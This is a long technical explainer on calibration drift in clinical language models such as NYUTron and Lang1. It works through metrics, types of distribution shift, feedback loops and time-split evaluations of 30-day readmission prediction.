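# Calibration drift in language models trained on private specialist records

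## What calibration drift is

Calibration drift is a change over time in how well an unchanged predictive model's probabilities match what happens. When a model is calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability have the outcome. A hospital can build a calibrated model and find some years later that 30% of those patients have the outcome, because the patients, the treatments or the way staff record information has changed. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic algorithm called T-MACS, attributes drift partly to the algorithm being static, because its developers derived it from one sample over one fixed period.

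The same thing can happen to a domain language model, which is trained on text or coded records from one specialist field, and often from one organisation. For example, a hospital model might read the discharge note, which a doctor writes when a patient leaves, and estimate the probability that the patient will return within 30 days. This helps hospitals decide who needs a longer stay or more support at home.

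### From a note to a probability

There are two common ways to get a probability out of a language model. One is to add a classification layer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, did this with NYUTron, a model that they trained on the notes of NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They first trained it to fill in hidden words in the notes. Then they took off the part of the network that fills in words and put a linear layer in its place. That layer takes the 768 numbers with which the network represents a note and computes one score for "no" and one for "yes". The standard conversion from two scores to a probability is

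p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_no) + exp(z_yes))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a "yes" score 2.94 below the "no" score gives 0.05.

The other way keeps the part of the model that produces text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method in work on a later model, Lang1, at the same hospital system. The researchers followed the note with a question asking whether the patient would return within 30 days, with the options "A. no" and "B. yes". A language model gives every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. The researchers kept only the scores of the answer options and normalised them to add up to 1. The formula is the one above, with the scores for "A" and "B" in place of the layer's two outputs.

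GPT-4o is one of several models whose scores are not available, so the Lang1 team sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. This gives estimates in steps of 0.1. If the model's underlying probability of "yes" is 5%, all ten answers will be "no" about 60% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. This method is crude for an outcome that affects about one in nine patients.

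In either case, fine-tuning links the number to real outcomes. The developers give the model old notes with known outcomes and adjust it to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. On average, the penalty is smallest when the probabilities equal the true ones, so training pushes the scores towards the frequencies in the training records. For both NYU readmission models, those records end in May 2021. Unless somebody retrains or adjusts the model, its scores keep reflecting the period those records cover.

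### Calibration and discrimination

Write f(X) for the model's score on note X, and Y = 1 for a readmission. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Drift means that the left-hand side changes from one period to another while f stays fixed.

The formula above applies to groups of patients with the same score. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this condition moderate calibration and place it third on a scale of four. The first level, mean calibration, requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Strong calibration, the fourth level, requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian. It is even harder to achieve with free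 text, because hardly any two notes are alike.

A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would satisfy the formula but would not distinguish patients who are likely to return from those who are not. A second property to check is therefore discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who return above patients who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

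The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with an ovarian cancer model whose AUROC is 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

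### Measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |oₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in bin k, N the total, oₖ the share of the bin that had the outcome and p̄ₖ the mean prediction. Machine-learning papers often use another version, which compares how often the model's chosen answer is right with the model's confidence in that answer. *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment* (2025) uses this version. It can hide errors in a risk model, because patients with a predicted risk of 5% and patients with a predicted risk of 95% both count as "95% confident" and share a bin. If their true risks are 7% and 97%, and the groups are equally large, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero, even though the model underestimates the risk in both groups.

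The choice of bins also matters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues used 15 bins for Lang1. If the bins are equally wide, the first covers every score below 6.7%, which may include most patients when the outcome is fairly rare. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a study of hospital risk models over time, used bins with equal numbers of patients in its calibration graphs.

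The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, with yᵢ equal to 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

It reflects calibration and discrimination together, and it also moves with how common the outcome is.

The calibration intercept α and slope β come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β · logit(p)

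The ideal values are an intercept of α = 0 and a slope of β = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

There are two intercepts in circulation, and it pays to keep them apart. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out both models. One can fit α and β jointly, as above, or fix β at 1 and fit the intercept alone:

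logit P(Y = 1) = α₁ + logit(p)

The fixed-slope intercept α₁ measures whether the model's predictions are too high or too low overall (calibration-in-the-large). A negative value means the model overestimates risk. The joint intercept is instead the log-odds of the outcome for a patient with a prediction of exactly 50%, and a readmission model may have few such patients.

### A thousand discharges, a year apart

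Suppose that the model scores 1,000 discharges. It gives 800 patients a score of 0.05 and 200 patients a score of 0.35. Of the 800, 40 come back within 30 days; of the 200, 70 do. Both shares match the scores exactly, and the overall rate of 11% is close to the one in the NYU records. A year later another 1,000 discharges get the same scores in the same numbers, but now 56 and 90 patients come back, or 7% and 45%. The ECE was zero and is now

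0.8 × |0.07 − 0.05| + 0.2 × |0.45 − 0.35| = 0.036

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who returned and one who did not, in which the returning patient has the higher score, with ties counted as half. In the first year 110 patients returned and 890 did not, which makes 97,900 pairs. The returning patient had the higher score in 70 × 760 = 53,200 of them, and the scores tied in 39,500, so the AUROC was 72,950 / 97,900 = 0.745. A year later it was 92,742 / 124,684 = 0.744.

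| Measure | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among patients at 0.05 | 5% | 7% |
| Readmissions among patients at 0.35 | 35% | 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.036 |
| Brier score | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Intercept, slope fixed at 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Intercept, fitted jointly | 0 | 0.43 |
| Slope, fitted jointly | 1 | 1.03 |
| AUROC | 0.745 | 0.744 |

The AUROC barely changes because the 0.35 group is still riskier, by about the same odds ratio. The change does show up in the fixed-slope intercept, where a value of 0.39 means that the odds of readmission are now about 1.5 times what the scores imply. It does not show up in the slope, which people rely on. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, reviewed 33 validation papers and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. The Brier score rises, but this is weak evidence of drift, because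 a model with the correct new probabilities, 0.07 and 0.45, would still score 0.102. Nearly all of the rise comes from readmission becoming more common and therefore harder to predict.

The two intercepts agree here because the slope is close to 1. If instead 56 of the 800 and 54 of the 200 had returned in the second year, the total would be 110, as predicted, and the fixed-slope intercept would be 0. The joint fit would give a slope of 0.68 and an intercept of −0.57, but that intercept would not indicate general overestimation. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits the slope and intercept jointly and interprets a negative intercept as overall overprediction, which is safe only when the slope is near 1.

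The original change, to 56 and 90, is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* approximates the standard error of the fixed-slope intercept as one over the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), which is about 0.11 here, and the intercept is 0.39. With 100 discharges instead of 1,000, the standard error would be 0.35, and the same drift would be indistinguishable from noise. A full calibration curve needs even more data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, which requires about 1,800 discharges at an 11% rate.

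The numbers above are invented and show only that the pattern is possible. *Validation is not enough*, a follow-up of clinical AI systems in use, reports the same pattern, with slopes and intercepts drifting substantially while the AUROC stayed acceptable.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

Hospitals mostly use such scores to decide whether to act, intervening when a score exceeds some cut-off. In principle, the cut-off reflects a trade-off between needless interventions and missed cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each useful one. The NYUTron team instead chose a threshold of 0.07 because the model then flagged more than 80% of readmissions in the validation data.

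Suppose the hospital acts when a patient's risk of return is at least 7%. Of the thousand discharges, the model flags the same 200 patients in both years. This is correct in the first year, when the other 800 have a risk of 5%. A year later, those 800 return at a rate of 7%, so the hospital should act on them too, but the model flags none of them. Because the number of flagged patients hasn't changed, staff can't detect the problem from their daily workload.

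With a threshold of 20%, the same drift would leave every decision correct, because 7% is still below the threshold and 45% is still above it. Drift harms decisions only when it moves a group of patients across the threshold. But when staff use the number itself, for instance to tell a patient that the risk is 35%, the error matters even if no one crosses the threshold.

Overestimating risk leads to too much treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

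### Random, temporal and external test sets

Whether a test can reveal drift depends on where its data come from. A random test set is a sample from the same period as the training data, which the developers hold back. A temporal test set comes from a later period. An external test set, in the sense used from here on, comes from another organisation. (Usage varies: Van Calster, Collins and colleagues count data from a different period as external too.)

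The readmission data at NYU show all three. Jiang, Chen and colleagues randomly split notes from January 2013 to May 2021 into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. They used two temporal test sets, one from June to December 2021 and one from 2024. For the external test, they used MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from Beth Israel hospital in Boston.

A random test set cannot show drift, because its patients were treated in the same wards and the same years as the training patients. A good result on it shows that the model was well calibrated at the start. A temporal test set, drawn from later years, shows whether the fixed model stayed calibrated, and two such sets from different periods can begin to show how its calibration changes over time.

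An external test checks whether a model works at another site. Only 6% of the MIMIC-III discharges in the NYU test led to readmission, against about 11% at NYU, so a model trained at NYU would overestimate risk in Boston by a wide margin unless the notes themselves accounted for the difference. Conventional models often have this problem. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an AUROC near 0.90 for a thyroid cancer model on outside patients, but a calibration slope of 0.304 and only 0.613 observed events for each one predicted. The model was badly calibrated for those patients, but this is not evidence of drift, because they came from a different place.

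### When the records are private

A private corpus is a body of training records that outsiders cannot inspect because the records are confidential or proprietary. The NYU notes are an example, since both NYU papers state that the records cannot be made public. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) describes another readmission model built on the notes of a single hospital system, but has a placeholder instead of the system's name.

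The first consequence is that outsiders cannot repeat the test. They can run a similar model on public records such as MIMIC-III, but the hospital, the patients and the period all change at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. There are partial remedies. Jiang, Liu and colleagues offer a limited, de-identified dataset on reasonable request, subject to ethical approval. Jiang, Chen and colleagues plan a secure service to which trusted researchers could submit models and get back standard results without access to patient data. This service would help outsiders test for drift only if the hospital kept adding new years of notes.

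The second consequence is that usually only the organisation that owns the records can detect drift. A doctor who reads a score of 0.35 can't judge calibration from that one patient, who either returns or does not. Detecting drift requires keeping the scores, waiting for the outcomes, and matching the two for many hundreds of patients. The wait between prediction and recorded outcome, called the label delay, is at least 30 days here. Even the organisation's own records can miss readmissions. At NYU a patient counts as readmitted if the system's records contain an admission note within 30 days, so a patient who goes to a hospital outside the system presumably counts as not readmitted. If more patients start going elsewhere, the recorded readmission rate falls, and the model will seem to overestimate risk even if just as many people are falling ill again.

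## Theory: which changes in the data break calibration

A trained model is a fixed function from notes to probabilities, so when its calibration drifts, the cause lies in the notes, the outcomes or the link between them. The joint distribution of notes X and outcomes Y factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of notes that a hospital produces, and P(Y | X) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with a given note. In the other factoring, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X | Y) is the mix of notes among patients who have the outcome and among those who don't. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

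In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a hospital opens a heart-failure unit and writes more notes about heart failure, but a patient with any given note is as likely to return as before. In prevalence shift, which machine-learning papers call label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. During a flu outbreak, more of the patients with a cough have influenza, but the notes on patients with and without influenza read as before. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a hospital starts phoning patients the day after discharge, and fewer return, although their notes look the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a new guideline under which doctors label the same findings differently.

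These categories overlap because prevalence shift also changes the risk associated with a given note. By Bayes' theorem, if P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed, P(Y | X) changes too. Unlike other changes in that risk, this one follows a simple formula.

### When the outcome becomes more common

Write π for the share of patients with the outcome in the training records and π′ for the share now. The odds for a patient with note x are

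P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

Prevalence shift leaves the first bracket alone and changes only the second, the prior odds. So

new odds = old odds · k, where k = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The multiplier k is the same for every patient, and everyone's log-odds move by the constant ln k.

Suppose readmissions rise from 11% to 15%. The prior odds go from 0.124 to 0.176, so their ratio, k, is 1.43. A prediction of 0.30 has odds of 0.429. Multiplying by k raises the odds to 0.612, so the prediction should now be 0.38. Similarly, a prediction of 0.05 should become 0.07. An unchanged model still gives 0.30 and 0.05. If it was calibrated before, its fixed-slope intercept is now ln 1.43, or 0.36, and its slope is still 1.

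The AUROC stays the same because the notes, and therefore the scores, keep the same distribution among patients with the outcome and among those without it. van Amsterdam (2024) proves this for the AUROC and for sensitivity and specificity at every threshold in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. A better model would not help with calibration. In an example from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), one class grows from 50% to 80% of cases, and even the best possible classifier needs correcting.

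A registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia, covering 2010 to 2020, shows much the same pattern. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that on later patients the model's discrimination held and its slope stayed near 1, but its intercept moved and it overpredicted death. The paper calls this level drift, as opposed to structural drift, in which the predictors' weights change. Of 37 adjusted associations between a predictor and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, but the changes partly cancelled out in the fitted model. Prevalence shift would explain the pattern, but so would a form of concept shift, such as a new treatment that cut every patient's odds of death by the same factor.

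The formula can also get the direction of the error wrong when more than prevalence changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Prevalence shift alone (k = 1.75) would have made the model underestimate risk, but it overestimated risk, with a slope of 0.63.

Van Amsterdam argues that prevalence shift is more plausible in diagnosis than in prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease is already there and causes the symptoms, so it can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. In prognosis, the patient's condition comes before the outcome, so the natural change is in the mix of patients, which should change the AUROC but not calibration. To test this, he took 1,170 validations of cardiovascular models from a published review and looked at how much the AUROC changed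 from the original study to the validation. The variance of that change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The review also had no figures on calibration, so the claim about calibration remains untested.

Predicting readmission is prognosis, but a discharge note mixes possible causes of readmission, such as age, with symptoms, which are effects of a disease the patient already has. The theory gives clear answers only when the inputs are all causes or all effects, and developers can't easily limit a note to one kind.

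### When the mix of patients changes

Covariate shift looks harmless, because the risk that goes with each note stays the same. It can break calibration anyway, because calibration is an average over all the patients who get the same score. Suppose that a score of 0.2 covers two types of note that the model fails to tell apart, one with a true risk of 0.1 and the other with a true risk of 0.3. When the two types are equally common, 20% of these patients have the outcome and the model is calibrated. If the mix moves to 20:80, the observed rate becomes

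0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26

Each patient's risk and score are unchanged. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari, 2020) also finds that very small covariate shifts can destroy calibration.

Van Amsterdam's theorem that calibration survives a change in the mix requires f(x) to equal P(Y=1 | x) for every note x in the training distribution. This is stricter than the same paper's definition of calibration, which groups patients by score. The example above meets the definition but not the theorem's condition, so it doesn't contradict his result. A model that meets the stricter condition stays calibrated under covariate shift as long as no new kinds of note appear. The condition is close to strong calibration, the utopian ideal, but coming near it may still help. In the simulations of *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction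 Models*, a modest shift in the mean of a predictor left the median calibration-in-the-large at zero for every model tested and slightly lowered the slope for some.

A weaker condition, called multicalibration, also gives immunity, but only to some shifts. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, state it as

E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0

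for every weighting h in some chosen family. With h = 1 this is ordinary calibration. With h equal to 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else, it is calibration among patients over 80. If the family includes the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more common note x has become, the model stays calibrated after that shift. In the example, w is 0.4 for the low-risk notes and 1.6 for the high-risk ones, and the left-hand side is

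0.5 × 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.5 × 1.6 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.06

This is the gap between 0.20 and 0.26. To bring it to zero, the developers would have had to give the two types different scores. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantee to cases where the family contains only a good approximation of the ratio.

A hospital can therefore protect a model against changes it can name in advance, such as an older population or a new ward, by calibrating it within each of those groups, but notes can change in countless other ways. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem hopeless when the ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved. If the ratio is known or can be estimated, reweighting the old labelled cases restores calibration, provided there are enough of them. With a private corpus, mostly only the owner can do this. A clinic that licenses another hospital's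 model has no old cases to reweight, and *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) notes that privacy and ownership often prevent whoever has to recalibrate from accessing the training data.

### When staff record different things

Records can change while the patients stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what staff could observe about a patient, X, from what the record contains, X\*. The difference depends on which tests and questions staff choose and when, a process the paper calls clinical presence. A clinical presence shift is a change in that process while everything else stays fixed. The model receives only X\*, and the shift changes both the distribution of X\* and the risk associated with a given X\*, so it is both covariate shift and concept shift.

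Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients live alone, but doctors mention it only when it worries them. They mention it in 100 notes, and 30 of those patients are readmitted. Of the other 200 who live alone, 24 are readmitted, and of the 700 who live with someone, 56 are. A model trained on these notes learns to associate the phrase "lives alone" with a 30% risk. Then the hospital adds living arrangements to its note template. The phrase now appears in 300 notes, and 54 of those patients, or 18%, are readmitted. If the model used only this phrase, it would now predict about 152 readmissions among the same 1,000 people, although the actual number is still 110.

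Jeanselme and colleagues looked for such effects in MIMIC-III, using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict survival. The public version has shuffled dates, which rules out a comparison across years, but it keeps the day of the week. Among patients who did well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. They trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then evaluated both sets on the same group of weekend patients. The C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, differed between weekday-trained and weekend-trained models by 0.011 when the models also learned to predict the timing and type of the next tests. The difference was 0.016 for models that did not use the pattern of testing and 0.017 for models that used only the latest results and the number of tests.

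These differences are weak evidence about calibration because they concern ranking and are about as large as their standard deviations. They still count against the common advice to make a model more robust by discarding information about the recording process. Developers could hardly follow that advice with notes, since every sentence reflects someone's decision to write it.

Putting a model into use can change the records. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* notes that staff are far more likely to record a model's predictors once the model is in use. The review adds that the link between recording and outcome is unlikely to be causal, so it may not carry over to other settings. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in measurement and registration among the reasons every model has an expiry date, which usually goes unstated.

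### Overconfidence without drift

A model's calibration slope can fall below 1 on new data even when the data has not shifted. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model too flexible for the amount of training data fits noise, which makes its predictions for new patients too extreme.

In a fine-tuned network, overly extreme scores come from the penalty used in training. For a patient who returned, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of return, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. If the network can identify that patient's note by a chance detail, such as a rare drug name, further training can keep raising the score. The next patient on the same drug then also gets an extreme score, even though the drug may have no bearing on whether they return. If the calibration slope is 0.5 and the jointly fitted intercept is 0, 75% of patients with a score of 0.90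 return, as do about 9% of those with a score of 0.01.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) describe most existing classifiers, including deep networks, as uncalibrated and often overconfident. A domain language model is likely to have this problem because it is large and one organisation may have only a few thousand labelled cases of a rare outcome. Pretraining on more unlabelled notes improves how the model represents the text but doesn't add labelled outcomes.

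A random test set cannot show drift on its own, but it provides a baseline for later tests. If the slope is 0.7 both on held-back patients from the training years and on patients three years later, the model was overconfident from the beginning and its slope hasn't drifted. Someone who ran only the later test could easily blame the 0.7 on the passage of time.

### When staff act on the score

Hospitals use risk models to change outcomes, and later check the models against those changed outcomes. Suppose 200 patients each have a predicted readmission risk of 0.35, and 70 of them would return after an ordinary discharge. Nurses visit all 200 at home and prevent 28 of the returns. The other 42 patients still return, which is 21% of the 200, so a calibration check shows the model overpredicting by 14 percentage points. But the score was right about the risk without a visit, which is what the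 hospital needed to know when deciding whom to visit.

Refitting the model to these outcomes would make it predict 0.21 for such patients. If the hospital visits only patients above 0.25, the hospital will stop visiting them, and their risk will go back to 35%. The refitted number is a patient's risk if nurses visit, but the hospital would be using it to decide whether to send nurses.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for warnings of septic shock. When the model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall within six hours, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. The prediction then looks wrong, so the model appears less accurate the better the treatment works.

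They also describe a loop in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such cases, the next version of the model predicts 0%. This loop is harder to notice than the first because the deaths appear to confirm the low predictions, so a calibration check may find little wrong.

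Both cases are hypothetical. They show that the mechanism is possible, but not how large its effect is in practice. Researchers can estimate the effect by randomising wards or hospitals to use the model or not, then comparing outcomes with those under usual care. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers can also predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment. With ordinary records, this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which is a strong assumption. Recording how often staff act on a warning also helps. If they nearly always do and the model seems to overpredict, the warnings may be preventing the predicted outcomes.

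### What notes without outcomes cannot show

Concept shift cannot in general be detected from notes alone, even though notes arrive every day and outcomes arrive late. Unlabelled notes are draws from P(X). If P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not, the notes have the same distribution before and after the change, and so does anything computed from them, including the model's scores. A drift detector that uses only notes and scores would therefore raise the alarm equally often with or without the shift, however much data it had. In the earlier example of a thousand discharges, the scores were the same in both years while the true risks rose.

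Having old outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues point out that the best predictor depends on P(Y | X), so when P(Y | X) differs between periods, no single predictor is best in all of them. They propose looking for input features whose relation to the outcome has stayed the same across several settings. This requires labelled data from varied settings and a future that resembles them. They tested the method on poverty, income and electricity use. Van Amsterdam concludes that if a change of setting acts directly on the outcome, the old data alone can't be used to determine calibration in the new setting.

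Correction without outcomes is possible under assumptions that fix how P(Y | X) has changed. The best-known case is prevalence shift. A standard method, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Saerens, starts from the old prevalence and alternates two steps:

1. Adjust every patient's score with the odds formula, using the current guess of the new prevalence.
2. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the next guess.

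Suppose the hospital now sees 220 patients in 1,000 at 0.35 and 780 at 0.05, instead of 200 and 800. The guesses start at 11%, rise to 11.6% and then 12.1%, and settle at about 15%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the function this procedure maximizes is concave, so the procedure can't get stuck at a peak lower than the highest one.

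The method needs P(X | Y) to be unchanged and the training data to include patients with and without the outcome. It also needs a model that was reasonably accurate and calibrated on the old data, which an overfitted network is not. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that counts each case under its most likely label, so it tolerates poorer calibration. They tested it on images of digits and everyday objects, where a classifier usually gives one label a probability close to 1. In the readmission example no score is above 0.5, so their method would count every patient as a "no" and estimate a readmission rate of zero.

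Nothing in the notes themselves shows whether P(X | Y) is unchanged. The same 220 and 780 scores fit at least three accounts of what happened:

| What changed | True risk at 0.05 | True risk at 0.35 | Overall rate | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More high-risk patients, same risk for each score | 5% | 35% | 11.6% | None |
| Readmission more common, P(X \| Y) fixed | 7% | 43% | 15% | Multiply all odds by 1.43 |
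| More high-risk patients, and a follow-up programme that halves every risk | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.8% | Halve every score |

The two-step method gives 15% in all three cases. In the first case it would make a calibrated model miscalibrated, and in the third it would raise scores that are already twice as high as they should be. The hospital could tell the cases apart fairly quickly by counting readmissions. Among these 1,000 patients it should expect about 116, 150 or 58, and chance typically moves each count by about ten.

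## Time-split experiments on models trained on hospital records

A direct way to test for drift is to freeze a model and run it on records from after its training data end. Jiang, Liu and colleagues did this with NYUTron, the readmission model at NYU Langone, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues did it with Lang1. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) followed models at Stanford over more years, though those models read medical codes instead of notes. All three teams found that models ranked later patients less accurately, at least for some outcomes. They examined calibration much less closely, and at Stanford it did not always change along with ranking accuracy.

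### Ranking later patients at NYU

NYUTron has 109 million parameters, which makes it small for a language model. The team pretrained it on 7.25 million notes, about 4.1 billion words, and tested the fine-tuned model three times. (AUROCs are in percent from here on.)

| Test | Period | Discharges | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | Same years as training, to May 2021 | 45,283 | 84.13% |
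| Temporal test set | June to December 2021 | 53,916 | 80.2% |
| Live trial | January to April 2022 | 29,286 | 78.70% |

In the trial, NYUTron scored each discharge note when the doctor signed it, but nobody acted on the scores. Of the 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission, and the model had flagged 2,692 of these, a recall of 82.30%. Its precision was 20.58%, so about one in five flagged discharges led to a readmission. This implies roughly 13,100 flagged discharges, or 45% of the total.

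The fall from 84.13% to 80.2% can't reflect a steady rate of decay. The temporal test set begins the month after the training data end, and its midpoint is only three and a half months later. Losing 3.9 points in that time would mean losing more than 13 points a year, and at that rate NYUTron would have been ranking patients worse than chance by 2024, which it was not. Much of the fall probably comes from the random test set being too easy, because the training set has other notes from the same weeks and wards as each note in that test set, but none from the following autumn.

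The training set probably also has notes on patients in the random test set. Jiang, Chen and colleagues' counts for these labelled notes work out to 1.35 notes per patient in the training set and 1.06 in the random test set. A split by patient would give about the same ratio in both, so the team apparently split by note, which could put one of a patient's stays in the training set and the next in the test set. A model that had learned to recognise returning patients would do well on such a test.

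The researchers used notes from 2024 to test whether Lang1 benefited from recognising patients from its training data. When they removed those patients, the AUROC rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77%, which suggests that recognition didn't help. But the removed patients were on average 13 years older than the others, and Lang1's AUROC is lowest for the very old. Removing them should therefore have raised the AUROC anyway, which could have masked a small benefit from recognition.

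The second step, from 80.2% to 78.70%, is closer to a measurement of drift, because both sets of notes come from after the training period. The drop is small, and some of it may not be drift, because the team chose among models by their AUROC on the 2021 notes, which slightly inflates the 80.2% figure. Measured from the median of five training runs, 79.87%, the drop is 1.2 points, about twice its standard error by a common approximation.

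The season may matter too. The trial ran from January to April, and NYUTron's average AUROC over 2013 to 2021 was lower from January to March than in either of the next two quarters. The team had expected July to be the worst month because new doctors start then and write in a different style. It was second worst and varied most from year to year. The team considers the link with new doctors speculative without more years of data.

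Experiments on Lang1 extend the record to 2024. Lang1 is a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or word-pieces) of NYU clinical text and 627 billion tokens from the web. The team fine-tuned the models on the same labelled notes as NYUTron and tested them on ReMedE, its own suite of five hospital tasks, with test notes from 2024. For readmission, the team also compared the billion-parameter Lang1 with NYUTron across three periods. Both models did worse on notes from late 2021 than on the random test set, and worse still on the 2024 notes. The paper shows this comparison as bars without values, but elsewhere gives the 76.5% for Lang1 in 2024.

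Prevalence shift can't explain the loss in AUROC, since a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect AUROC. The shift was also tiny, with readmissions making up 10.85% of the training notes, 11.15% of the notes from late 2021 and 11.29% of those from 2024. (The paper's text gives a range of 10.81% to 11.29% over all the sets, but its table lists 10.67% for the random test set.) Going from 10.85% to 11.29% multiplies the odds by 1.05, which would change a prediction of 0.30 to 0.31. If Lang1's calibration for readmission changed by more than that, something other than the overall readmission rate caused it.

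### The evidence on calibration at NYU

Jiang, Liu and colleagues conclude that NYUTron is well calibrated overall, based on two calibration curves, one for the notes from late 2021 and one for the trial. The curves plot the observed frequency of readmission against the predicted probability, and a calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. They did not recalibrate the model first, which makes the result more impressive, but they did divide every predicted probability by the largest one before plotting.

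Dividing each score by the largest score in the test set does not affect the AUROC, but it changes what the calibration curve means. If the largest score is 0.8, a patient with a score of 0.08 is plotted at 0.10. If the curve lies on the diagonal, 10% of such patients return to the hospital, so the model's original score is a fifth too low even though the plot shows perfect calibration.

Dividing each period's scores by the largest score in that period could also hide drift. Suppose the largest score is 0.8 in one period and 1.0 in the next, and both calibration curves lie on the diagonal after scaling. A patient with an unscaled score of 0.08 had a 10% risk in the first period and has an 8% risk in the second. The risk at that score has fallen by a fifth, but the two plots look identical. The divisor also depends only on the patient with the highest score, and a hospital scoring today's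 discharges can't know what it will be.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the effect was small in the trial. Six doctors reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. The planned ones had a mean predicted probability of 82.1%, with a spread of 27.3 points. If this spread is a standard deviation and these are the unscaled scores, the largest score must have been at least 0.91, because scores with that mean and a lower maximum could not vary that much. The division would then have raised the scores by at most 10%. There is no comparable figure for the 2021 notes.

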